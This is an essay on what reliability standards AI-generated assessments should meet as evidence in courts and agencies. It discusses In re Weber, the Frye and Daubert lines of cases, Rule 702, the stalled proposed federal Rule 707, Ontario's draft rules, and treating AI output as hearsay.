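# What reliability standards AI-generated assessments should meet in legal and administrative decisions

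## The question and the legal tests for reliability

Courts and government agencies settle questions of fact, such as what a house was worth, whether a claimant is too ill to work, or what two companies meant by a phrase in their contract. Some of the answers now come from language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and respond to questions in ordinary language. An AI-generated assessment is a judgment that a language model makes about facts, people, value or meaning and that a legal or administrative decision relies on. American courts have required some proof of reliability from expert witnesses for about a century. Lawyers and judges have not settled whether a language model's assessments should meet the same requirement, a different one, or none.

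In an early case, *In re Weber* (2024), the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, decided a dispute over a family trust. The trust owned a vacation property in the Bahamas, and the beneficiary argued that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, calculated what the money would have earned and cross-checked the result with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that runs on a language model. Ranson could not remember what he had typed into Copilot, say which sources it had used, or explain how it works.

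The judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Copilot on the court's own computers what $250,000 invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021. One computer returned $949,070.97, which did not match Ranson's number. A second returned $948,209.63, and a third returned a little more than $951,000.

These figures lie within about 0.3% of one another. Schopf conceded that the differences were not large, but thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. That conclusion seems hasty, because answers that differ slightly could all be close enough for an award of damages, and agreement among them wouldn't show that they were right. Testing their accuracy requires comparing them with the correct figure, which could be calculated here by applying the fund's published returns to $250,000, year by year. Schopf also asked Copilot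 whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and read its cautious reply as a sign that its developers see the need for human supervision. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot can produce cautious statements about itself whether or not its calculations are correct.

The missing prompt (the text that Ranson gave the model) is the worse problem. Without it, nobody could repeat the check, and Ranson's figure may differ from the court's only because the two asked different questions. The figures come from a 2024 product and are weak evidence of what current models can calculate, but losing the prompt would be just as damaging today.

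Perhaps a judge in this position should demand the prompt and a rerun, test results on similar calculations, or an independent calculation by a human expert. Or perhaps a chance to question Ranson is enough. Courts have considered similar questions about evidence in cases involving lie detectors, toxicology and tires.

### Admissibility, weight and authenticity

Evidence law distinguishes admissibility, which is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence at all, from weight, which is how much the evidence counts once the court considers it. In US federal courts, the judge decides admissibility under *Rule 104. Preliminary Questions* and may consider almost any information in doing so. The jury decides weight, or the judge does if there is no jury.

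*Weber* is a useful illustration because Schopf, deciding the facts without a jury, ruled on both the admissibility and the weight of the evidence. Schopf admitted Ranson's reports over the trustee's objection, then gave the damages calculations no credit, for reasons mostly unrelated to AI. Ranson had calculated damages from 2004, although the trust did not own the property until 2008. He had left out the $485,000 that the trust received when it sold the property. He had also skipped the analysis that he himself called the industry standard, because it cost too much. A perfectly accurate chatbot would not have fixed these errors, and would still have calculated damages for the wrong years.

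After dealing with the calculations in Schopf, the Surrogate's Court turned to admissibility with later cases in mind. It held that lawyers who want to introduce AI-generated evidence must disclose that they used AI, and that the evidence should undergo a reliability hearing before it is admitted. Because this is a trial court's holding, it does not bind other judges. The court also distinguished material that AI generates from material that people prepare with AI's assistance, but the work of an expert who uses a chatbot to check his own arithmetic could plausibly fall into either category.

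A phone recording faked by an AI system raises a different issue, authenticity, which is whether an item is what the party offering it claims it is. In *Weber*, the dispute was over whether Copilot's numbers were reliable, and nobody doubted that Copilot had produced them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts the federal evidence rules, makes the same distinction. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) treats machine learning as a problem of reliability and not of authenticity.

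The older rules blur the line between authentication and reliability. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process "produces an accurate result," which sounds a lot like reliability. The committee's draft would move every question about the reliability of machine output from that rule to Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, and proposed Rule 707, which would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert.

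How evidence is classified affects how much a party has to prove. To authenticate an item, the proponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, so a screenshot could be enough to authenticate a chatbot's estimate. A party offering expert testimony must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not reliable.

### From *Frye* to Rule 702

The hearing that Schopf meant takes its name from a murder case. A jury in Washington, D.C., had convicted James Alphonso Frye of second-degree murder, and on appeal he objected that the trial judge had refused to hear an expert on a deception test. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the D.C. Circuit described the test as based on the idea that changes in emotion alter a person's systolic blood pressure. The expert was William Moulton Marston, a lawyer and psychologist whose name does not appear in the opinion. Lepore (2015),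 in *On Evidence*, used archives to uncover his part in the case.

The appeal failed. In a 669-word opinion, the judges held that the principle behind expert evidence must have gained general acceptance in its field, and that Marston's blood-pressure test had not. This became the general acceptance test. It appeals to judges because they can ask whether experts in the field are convinced, and do not have to evaluate the science themselves. The drawback is that courts exclude new methods, however good, until the field accepts them.

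Lepore recounts that *Frye* was the dominant test for seven decades and is still the rule in several states. It governed *Weber* because New York is one of them. Ranson insisted that fiduciary professionals generally accept Copilot for drafting expert reports, but he could not name any publication to support this. Schopf contrasted this with a 2022 case in which New York's highest court had approved software for analyzing DNA. The trial court in that case had held a full hearing, where experts explained the formulas and pointed to peer-reviewed articles.

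Even with better preparation, Ranson would have faced the question of whether the court should look for acceptance among trust professionals, who use chatbots, or among computer scientists, who study how chatbots fail. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, warn that courts may mistake a tool's popularity for scientific acceptance. That risk is considerable for a product that comes with office software.

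In 1993 the US Supreme Court dropped *Frye* as the federal test. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* was a suit by families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The justices held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress had enacted in 1975, had displaced general acceptance as the sole requirement, and that trial judges must act as gatekeepers who let in scientific testimony only if it is both relevant and reliable. They suggested four considerations, now known as the Daubert factors. The U.S. Supreme Court restated them in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999):

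- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- whether it has a high known or potential rate of error, and whether standards control how people operate it;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

Ranson's use of Copilot would have done badly on this list. People can test a chatbot on investment calculations, but he had no tests or error rate to show, and he could not recall his prompt, so he was not working to any controlling standard. But the justices did not intend gatekeeping to exclude every weak opinion. In *Daubert* they named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof as the ordinary ways to attack evidence that is "shaky but admissible," and people who think existing law can cope with AI still rely on that passage.

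*Daubert* required judges to evaluate an expert's methods, not the conclusions. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) showed that this separation was hard to maintain. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, developed lung cancer after years of putting his hands into transformer fluid, some of which contained industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that developed a different kind of cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. The experts also cited four studies of people. In two of them the researchers had declined to blame PCBs, a third never mentioned PCBs, and the subjects of the fourth had also eaten toxic rice oil.

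The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the justices upheld the exclusion. They reasoned that methods and conclusions are not entirely distinct, and that a court may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered." A judge need not accept an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so (*ipse dixit*). The justices also held that appeals courts should overturn such rulings only for abuse of discretion, so two trial judges' opposite rulings on similar evidence can both stand.

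Justice John Paul Stevens objected to part of this. Joiner's experts had weighed all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, while the trial judge had rejected them one at a time. Stevens asked why a court should keep a relevant conclusion from the jury if qualified people reached it by an acceptable method. His worry is fair, but the majority's idea of a gap between data and opinion applies rather well to language models. A model's high score on a law exam supports its valuation of a Bahamian beach house about as well as the studies of infant mice supported conclusions about Robert Joiner. *Treat Your AI Like an Opposing Expert* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, already advises attorneys to read AI output in this way and cites *Joiner* for the point about say-so, but it covers how lawyers should check what they use, not what courts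 should admit.

*Daubert* and *Joiner* concerned scientific testimony, but most AI-generated assessments are not scientific in the ordinary sense and look more like the opinions of an appraiser or a claims examiner. *Kumho Tire* extended the reliability requirement to expert testimony that isn't scientific. In that case, a tire blew out on a minivan, one passenger died, and the family's expert, Dennis Carlson, blamed a defect. Carlson's rule was to conclude that a tire was defective unless he found at least two of four physical signs of abuse. This tire was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures, and showed traces of the signs he was looking for, but he judged each trace insignificant. He could not say whether the tire had traveled 10,000 miles or 50,000.

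The U.S. Supreme Court held that the gatekeeping duty under *Daubert* covers every kind of expert, including those whose testimony rests on experience, which the lower appeals court had thought *Daubert* did not cover. Experts must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that experts in their field bring to their ordinary work. The four factors are a flexible guide, and judges may choose which ones fit. Justice Antonin Scalia added that this freedom does not allow judges to abandon gatekeeping.

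In *Kumho Tire*, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that general acceptance within a discipline proves nothing if the discipline itself is unreliable, as with astrology. By that reasoning, a whole profession's enthusiasm for chatbots would not establish that they are reliable. The issue in the case was whether Carlson could determine, by his method, why this particular tire had failed. Nobody denied that experts can learn a good deal by looking at and handling tires. Similarly, a court would have to ask whether one model is reliable for one kind of task, because whether language models are reliable in general is too broad a question.

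Breyer also mentioned a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff. Nobody can inspect how the tester does this, just as a judge can't follow a language model's calculation, but an examiner could test the person on samples already identified and count the mistakes. About the tester, Breyer asked only whether others in the field would accept the preparation, but he did suggest asking how often an engineer's experience-based method has gone wrong. So opacity alone probably doesn't rule out a method if someone has recorded how often it is wrong.

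The rule makers rewrote Rule 702 in 2000 in response to these cases, as their note in the U.S. Code (2023) records, and amended it again in 2023. In the version that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces publishes, which has also governed military trials since May 2025, a qualified expert may give an opinion if the proponent shows the court that it is more likely than not that:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
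- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) reliable principles and methods produced it;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The main change in 2023 was the addition of the words "more likely than not." Officially, this did not raise the standard, because judges were already supposed to apply it. But *Daubert* mentioned it only in a footnote, and the committee explained that some decisions had failed to apply it to the reliability requirements, in a passage reproduced by Open Casebook. According to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*, many courts had wrongly treated (b) and (d) as questions of weight, which let doubtful opinions reach the jury. The drafters also rewrote (d), which used to require that the expert had reliably applied the method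 and now requires that the opinion itself reflect a reliable application, so the judge has to look at what the expert concluded.

Rule 702 does not specify what evidence is enough to prove reliability. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the committee's reporter recalls that the geneticist Eric Lander, who was helping to lead a White House advisory project on forensic science, once asked for detailed standards in an official note. Lander suggested that the committee could "change a comma" in the rule to justify adding one. The reporter refused because such notes may only explain real changes to the text. The proponent must therefore prove reliability, but judges have to decide for themselves how much testing is enough. The division of questions between judge and jury could also change. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for May listed a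 possible change to Rule 104, which governs that division.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece. The software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. If the model gives "49" a probability of 60% and "48" a probability of 30% after "$9", asking the same question ten times will probably produce both figures. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely pieces are chosen, and at its lowest value the software always takes the most likely one. That removes most of the variation without making the answer any more correct. Answers also vary for reasons outside the model. A chatbot may search the web and find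 different pages on different days, or use a calculator program for the arithmetic on one occasion and not on another, and the company may replace the model overnight. Saying that an answer came from Copilot therefore does not identify a method. A court could instead test a configuration, meaning the exact model version, prompt, settings and tools that together produced an assessment, but Ranson could not have reconstructed the one behind his.

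Anyone can detect random variation by rerunning a prompt, but framing sensitivity and calibration take more work to assess. Framing sensitivity is change in a model's answer when someone words, orders or argues the question differently while the relevant facts stay the same. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model is miscalibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%.

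### Four views and five questions

There are roughly four views on the proper standard. Some lawyers and rule makers would require AI-generated assessments to pass the test for expert witnesses, which is the idea behind proposed Rule 707. Others think existing evidence law is enough for courts. A few judges would consult models themselves to help work out what words mean. Still others think government agencies, which mostly work outside the courtroom rules of evidence, need their own standard.

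These camps disagree partly about values, such as how much delay and expense accuracy is worth. But they also make different assumptions about five questions of fact:

- What counts as proof that a method works?
- Can anyone give a model's assessments an error rate, when most real disputes have no answer key?
- How much does the wording of the question change the answer?
- Does a model's stated confidence mean anything?
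- Do cross-examination and human review catch the errors?

People who expect a good cross-examiner to expose a bad estimate have little reason to want a new rule, but those who expect the lawyers, the judge and the reviewing official to miss it will want it tested beforehand.

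## The case for applying the expert-witness test

An expert who relies on a language model in a US federal court already has to satisfy Rule 702. The judge can ask what the expert typed, what evidence shows that the model handles such questions well, and whether the answer fits the facts of the case. A party might avoid this scrutiny by offering the model's answer without an expert. Supporters of a new rule want to close that gap. They argue that a court should test a machine's opinion as it would test the same opinion from a person.

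A party can introduce a computer's output without an expert witness in two ways. It can authenticate the output with a written certificate under Rule 902(13) and call no witness, or it can call an ordinary witness who ran the software. As an example of the second, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes facial recognition results introduced through someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The report, by committee chair Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, explains why members thought a new rule might be needed. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely stops a victim or a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin agrees that this needs fixing, but would use the hearsay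 rule.

Leaving the gap open would also favor litigants who take less care over their evidence. Suppose two insurers in similar lawsuits each want to prove that repairs to a flooded house would cost $38,000. One hires an appraiser, who must explain her method and whom the judge may exclude if the method is poor. The other has a clerk paste photographs of the house into a chatbot and print the reply. If the law tests only the appraiser, the more careful insurer runs the greater risk of having its estimate excluded. The justices in *Daubert* were willing to admit shaky evidence because they trusted cross-examination to expose a bad opinion. That safeguard is weaker for the printout, because nobody can put a chatbot under oath and the clerk can say only that he pasted in the photographs and printed the reply.

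### Copied data and interpreted data

At the committee's meeting in May 2026, Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, explained when the defenders think software output should have to meet the expert-witness test. (Federal defenders represent people charged with federal crimes who cannot afford a lawyer.) Investigators often use Cellebrite software to copy everything on a suspect's phone. Owens accepted that a plain copy may not need an expert to support it. But if someone then uses an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships in the copied data, the tool is doing an expert's work, and Owens thought courts should apply Rule 702 to the result.

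Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised on the proposal from the beginning, made the same distinction at that meeting. Her example of interpretation was software that determines who is a key contact. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, Roth said a judge today could admit that conclusion through an ordinary witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny, and called this option untenable.

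The distinction seems right to me­thodical skeptics and enthusiasts alike, because the two kinds of output go wrong in different ways.

Anyone can check a copied text message by looking at the phone. The claim that its sender ran a drug ring is an inference from hundreds of messages, and a detective who testified to it would probably have to explain the training and experience behind it. Similarly, anyone can check a clause that a language model quotes from a lease, but the model's account of what the landlord and tenant meant by it is an inference like the detective's.

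Courts drew the line between expert and ordinary knowledge with human abilities in mind, but language models also make mistakes on tasks that people can do without special expertise. For example, a rule that covers only what would count as expert testimony from a person would probably not cover a model's summary of a long email thread, even though the model can leave out the crucial email or invent one.

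### The rule as published

The committee responded by proposing Rule 707. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* paraphrases the version that the judiciary published in August 2025: machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness must satisfy the four requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d) if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The rule exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales. The committee's example of evidence it would cover was an AI diagnostic report concluding that the doctor in a malpractice case had missed a diagnosis.

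The committee considered adding a passage about machines to Rule 702 and decided against it. It had amended that rule only in 2023, and the passage would have been out of place in a rule that covers every kind of expert.

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. In June, the department also cast the only vote against publication on the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees. Even Furman was noncommittal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*, which reported that the drafters did not know whether the judiciary should ultimately approve the rule and wanted to hear from outsiders, including people in the tech industry.

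Slightly more than half of the written comments received by the February 2026 deadline favored some version of the rule, but few supported it as proposed. Of those 59 comments, 3 supported the rule without qualification, 27 supported it with revisions, 27 opposed it, and 2 fit none of these groups. Late comments brought the total to more than 70, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

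Commenters disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A hearing witness reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer a generative model's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). Both could be right, since many rulings in criminal cases never appear in a published opinion. The committee responded to most of the other complaints, which were about the drafting, in its May 2026 redrafts.

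### What counts as machine-generated

Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that the rule could impose a stricter test on evidence that courts admit every day, such as location data and surveillance footage. The worry looks overstated for footage, because a camera's recording is not an opinion and the published rule applied only to output that would be expert testimony if it came from a person. It is less clear whether the worry is overstated for location data, because software often has to estimate where a phone was. A lawyer with a weak case could still have used the vague wording to start a costly dispute over admissibility.

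The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and exempts facts that a court may accept without proof under the rule on judicial notice. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who is the committee's reporter and main drafter, gave the example of distances on Google Maps, which courts already accept this way. The Justice Department replied that judicial notice is too subjective to protect established technologies, many of which combine AI with other software. Roth expected courts to settle on which tools qualify after a period of transition.

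The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people define.

The drafters took this definition from a 2020 statute on national AI policy, which wasn't written to classify evidence. A chatbot's repair estimate counts as a prediction only if one reads the word a little loosely, and a phone's estimate of its own location might count too. Committee members asked for technical advice on the definition.

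### Whether the rule would invite evidence without experts

Some opponents shared the committee's aim but feared that the rule would have the opposite effect. *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, calls the goal laudable but argues that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. The concern is that a rule listing what a party must prove to admit AI output without an expert can look like official permission to offer it that way.

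How much this matters depends on what courts would do without Rule 707. The rule would loosen the law if judges now required an expert whenever a party offered an AI system's opinion. But Roth's point was that they don't have to, and litigators quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* warned that judges already take AI evidence at face value. So even the published text would have added a test where there may be none.

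Still, the committee took the fear seriously enough to consider three redrafts:

- Version One would always require an expert to establish that the output is reliable.
- Version Two would ordinarily require an expert for this, but would let the judge rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances.
- Version Three would require an expert at the trial as well, so that the opponent has someone to cross-examine.

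Committee members preferred Version Two. Under this draft the proponent must still meet the four requirements of Rule 702, and must also give the other side enough notice to respond. Capra argued for allowing the evidence without an expert in limited cases, because validation tests and unbiased studies can sometimes prove its reliability, and may do so more often as the technology develops.

Version Two seems the better choice on reliability, because an expert's presence doesn't make a tool more accurate. It would also limit expense. One objection to the published rule was that hiring specialists to analyze complex systems favors the richer party, and a strict requirement for experts would make this worse. Roth noted that the draft speaks of "providing" an expert, which she took to mean that a written statement could sometimes be enough. She also asked for a good-cause exception to the notice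 requirement, because defendants may not learn until trial that they need an expert.

The drawback of Version Two is that once the judge admits the output, the jury may see it with no expert there to question. The committee concedes in its draft note, the official commentary that would accompany the rule, that the lack of cross-examination is a concern. It suggests that the opponent challenge the output with studies, its own expert, or examples of contradictory outputs from the system, and that the judge warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Version Three would have addressed the problem more directly by always requiring an expert, but Rule 707 would then have added almost nothing to Rule 702.

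### What the judge would examine

The insurer's $38,000 printout is a useful test of the draft note, which lists what a judge should usually consider. The first item is whether the system's training data represent the people or things in the case. This suits a facial recognition program, which may do badly on faces unlike those it was trained on, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. Developers rarely publish their training data in detail, so neither the insurer nor the homeowner could say how many flooded houses the data include, and knowing the number wouldn't help much in judging the estimate's accuracy.

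Validation is more useful here. The committee would have the judge ask whether anyone has tested the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to those of the case. For the insurer, that would mean giving the model photographs of other flooded houses whose repair bills are known and comparing its estimates with the bills. *Joiner* suggests that a high score on a general exam would not be enough. The note does not specify how similar the circumstances must be, so the parties could argue about whether tests on houses in Ohio show that the model is reliable for a house in Louisiana.

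The judge would also look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Charles Ranson, the expert in *Weber*, would have had trouble on this point because he couldn't remember his prompt. A party may not be able to reconstruct the configuration later, since the developer may have withdrawn the model, so the clerk would have to save the prompt, the photographs and the exact model version on the day of the assessment.

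The note also says judges should consider whether anyone other than the developer has evaluated the system, and whether those evaluators and the opponent can get access to it, for example through research licenses. A public chatbot is easier to access than much specialist forensic software because the homeowner's lawyer can open an account and run the same photographs herself, though she still can't see inside the model. The last item on the list is whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, including what a human expert would have to disclose.

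None of these items sets a threshold. The committee mentions "a low rate of error" without saying how low, and it is hard to say whether anyone can establish an error rate for a model's assessments. But the list gives a judge something to ask for, which the text of Rule 702 mostly doesn't.

### Processes that nobody can explain

In its draft note, the committee advises that when nobody can explain a system's results, the court should in most cases find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. This is the most important passage for language models, although the committee attributes the problem to a machine's having "developed the ability to program itself," which describes a language model poorly. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers until the model's predictions improve, and people cannot yet fully explain how those numbers produce a particular answer.

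Taken alone, this part of the note would exclude nearly every AI-generated assessment. But the committee also gives the proponent an alternative, which is to have an expert describe how the developers trained the system and to show, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The note compares this to testimony from experience, where a witness must explain how that experience leads to a reliable conclusion. The committee seems to have in mind someone like the perfume tester in *Kumho Tire*.

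For language models, the exception would therefore become the usual route, and showing that they are reliable would depend almost entirely on test results. Relying on tests is sensible, because a fluent explanation of how a model reached $38,000 could be wrong even if the figure is right, or right even if the figure is wrong. Requiring an expert on the model's training is harder to justify. Few people outside the developer know in any detail how a commercial model was trained, and an insurer with good test results on flooded houses would gain little from a witness who explained neural networks in general.

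### Whether machines need criteria of their own

Some commenters thought the committee had borrowed from the wrong rule. The witness who searched the case law argued that Rule 707 should be independent of Rule 702 and should set criteria suited to machines. This argument has some merit. Rule 702's phrase "reliable principles and methods" fits an appraiser who follows a manual better than it fits a chatbot, and a model's answer when asked whether it considered an alternative explanation is weak evidence of whether it did.

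Capra replied that separate criteria would create a confusing double system. Experts often rely on AI output, so a judge would have to apply one standard to the expert's testimony and another to the output it rests on. The same $38,000 estimate might pass or fail depending on who presented it, which is the problem Rule 707 was supposed to solve. Capra did accept that the drafters could copy the wording of Rule 702 into the new rule instead of just referring to it, and the redraft does this.

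I think Capra has the stronger argument about the rule's text, but his solution does not completely remove the mismatch. The questions designed for machines, about validation, records and access, are in the draft note to Rule 707, and that rule would not apply to an expert like Ranson who checks a calculation with a chatbot and then testifies. A judge applying Rule 702 could use those questions but would not have to.

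### Ontario's draft rules

*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes a different arrangement, drafted for civil cases by the province's Civil Rules Committee under Justice Peter Lauwers of the Court of Appeal. The draft rules cover any evidence that a party acknowledges an AI system produced in whole or in part. The court may require the party to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to supply evidence that the output is valid and reliable. The drafters are especially concerned about unrepresentative samples and about discrimination that Ontario's human rights law prohibits. A separate presumption against admission applies to deepfakes and other AI material that a party has not disclosed.

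According to Wilbur, the Ontario test depends on how the evidence was made, not on whether an expert presents it. This would avoid the awkward result of applying different rules to Ranson's chatbot check and the clerk's printout. But the American draft says that the proponent "must establish" reliability, while an Ontario court "may require" proof of it, so a busy Ontario judge could presumably choose not to ask for that proof.

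The Ontario draft also covers prompts more fully than the American list, which has no separate item for them. Lauwers expects that an AI system asked to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues would give materially different results if asked to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. But prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy and may be privileged, so the draft leaves disclosure to the judge's discretion. A party may keep its prompts secret, but Lauwers warns that the court may then refuse the evidence because the prompts could have distorted it.

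This looks like a workable compromise because a party can keep its prompts private by not relying on their output. Lauwers's committee has sent an amended version to Ontario's attorney general, and in early November 2026 he expected the revised text that month.

### What became of Rule 707

The American project has slowed. In May 2026 the committee agreed that it had changed Rule 707 so much that it would have to publish the rule again for comment, but decided not to do so yet. Members agreed unanimously to discuss Version Two at a conference with technologists and practicing lawyers in the fall, and the Standing Committee accepted this plan in June. The judiciary's next set of proposals, published in August, included evidence rules 104 and 902 but not 707, according to U.S. Courts.

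Delay is a serious problem for a federal rule, because the rule has to pass through two committees, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. By then, the models that prompted it will be long out of date, which is a reason to base the rule on testing rather than on any particular technology.

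The committee scheduled the conference for its October meeting in Boston. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defense lawyers, wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the purpose was to decide whether the drafts on AI output and deepfakes are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Until someone revives it, a federal judge who receives the clerk's printout will have to rely on the existing rules.

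## The case for relying on existing evidence law

With Rule 707 on hold, judges will continue to apply the existing evidence rules to AI output. The Justice Department, which voted against publishing the draft rule, supports this approach, as do the American Bar Association and several litigation groups. They say that judges already have the tools they need and that parties rarely offer an AI system's opinion without an expert.

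The law professor Jeffrey Bellin agrees with most of this. In the abstract that Solum reproduces, Bellin writes that the rules already require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable, and already let courts catch forgeries. He would apply the hearsay rule only to non-expert witnesses who repeat what an AI system "told" them.

### The tools judges already have

The case of the clerk who prints a chatbot's $38,000 repair estimate is a fair test of the first view. Rule 702 doesn't cover him, but other federal rules might keep the estimate out. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialized knowledge, so the clerk could not adopt the estimate as his own. Rule 602 limits him to what he knows personally, which is only what appeared on his screen. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative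 value.

A judge who distrusted the printout could probably exclude it under these rules, but none of them requires the judge to ask whether the estimate is reliable. The clerk can say that he is only reporting the chatbot's opinion and that he knows firsthand what it was. Rule 403 favors admission in close cases.

Two criminal cases from 2025 give some idea of what judges do in practice. Daniel Capra, reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, summarized both in an April 2026 memo to the committee. In *United States v. Gafford*, a woman whose mail had not been arriving did a test run with mail to her brother, then mailed an Apple AirTag, a small location tracker, to her own home. The AirTag ended up at the defendant's address. He objected that she couldn't explain how an AirTag works, but the appeals court held that her testimony was enough to authenticate the result.

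In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had taken from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone network. The defendant's experts said that AI had probably helped produce the spreadsheets and that someone had modified the data several times. Prosecutors had only a certificate stating in general terms where the files came from. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without more evidence that they were accurate.

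Both results seem sensible, but Capra was uneasy because the courts reached them under the authenticity rules, which demand little proof. He also thought the *Gogic* judge had arguably treated a reliability problem as an authenticity problem. Another judge could have accepted the certificate.

But neither case involved a language model's judgment, and these were the examples Capra had after more than two years of study. That gives some support to the claim that AI opinions offered without an expert are rare at trial. They may matter more before trial. Capra also described *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), in which a man sued the St. Louis police after a mistaken facial recognition match led to his arrest and imprisonment. He said the officers had no training in the software. The evidence rules could not have helped him much, since they mostly govern what happens in a courtroom.

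### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what the statement says. If a neighbor told a police officer that Tom broke the window, the officer usually can't repeat this at trial to prove that Tom did it, because the neighbor was not under oath and Tom's lawyer can't ask her how well she could see. The officer may repeat her words for another purpose, such as explaining why he went to Tom's house.

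The federal definition of hearsay covers only statements by a person, so the hearsay rule doesn't apply if the officer testifies instead that ChatGPT named Tom. Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI systems. He reasons that people are the most complex machines of all, and that the law already has rules for when a witness may repeat what another person said. Under his definition, the officer's testimony about ChatGPT would be inadmissible unless a hearsay exception applied.

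Existing evidence law would handle some cases well. Suppose a man sues a developer because its chatbot advised him to take a dangerous dose of a drug. He wants to prove that the chatbot gave the advice, not that the advice was true, so the hearsay rule would not keep out the chat log. Or suppose an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund. The customer could argue that the promise counts as the airline's own statement, which the customer may use against it.

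The hearsay exceptions fit less well when a party wants the jury to accept a model's output as true. The Haub Advocacy blog points out that most of them assume a human speaker. For instance, courts admit what people blurt out after a shock because the speaker has had little time to invent a lie, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot. Bellin could reply that courts should exclude AI statements that fit no exception. That default is reasonable for the officer's testimony, but it would also exclude output from a model with an excellent record on the task.

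Two other hearsay exceptions might let AI assessments in. One covers routine business records, including opinions, on the theory that businesses have good reason to keep accurate records. An insurer that runs every claim through the same model could argue that its $38,000 estimate is such a record. Once the insurer showed that it made these records routinely, the homeowner would have to show that the method was untrustworthy. Rule 702 would require the insurer to prove that the method was reliable, so the hearsay rule could protect the homeowner less than Rule 702 in this case.

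The other is the residual exception in Rule 807, which lets a judge admit a hearsay statement that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. A judge applying it to a repair estimate would want to know how often the model gets such estimates right. Rule 702 and its case law offer more guidance on that question of reliability than Rule 807 does.

The federal rule makers object to the hearsay approach because hearsay doctrine relies on cross-examination, which a model cannot undergo. This objection isn't decisive on its own, because people whose statements come in through a hearsay exception usually don't face cross-examination either. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth groups machines with absent speakers as sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose, and thinks the law gives litigants too few ways to challenge such sources.

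A better version of the objection is that ChatGPT can't be called as a witness. When a judge excludes the neighbor's statement, the party who wants it can usually call the neighbor, which gives the jury better evidence. The nearest substitute for calling ChatGPT is calling an expert on the model's reliability, and Rule 702 governs that expert's testimony.

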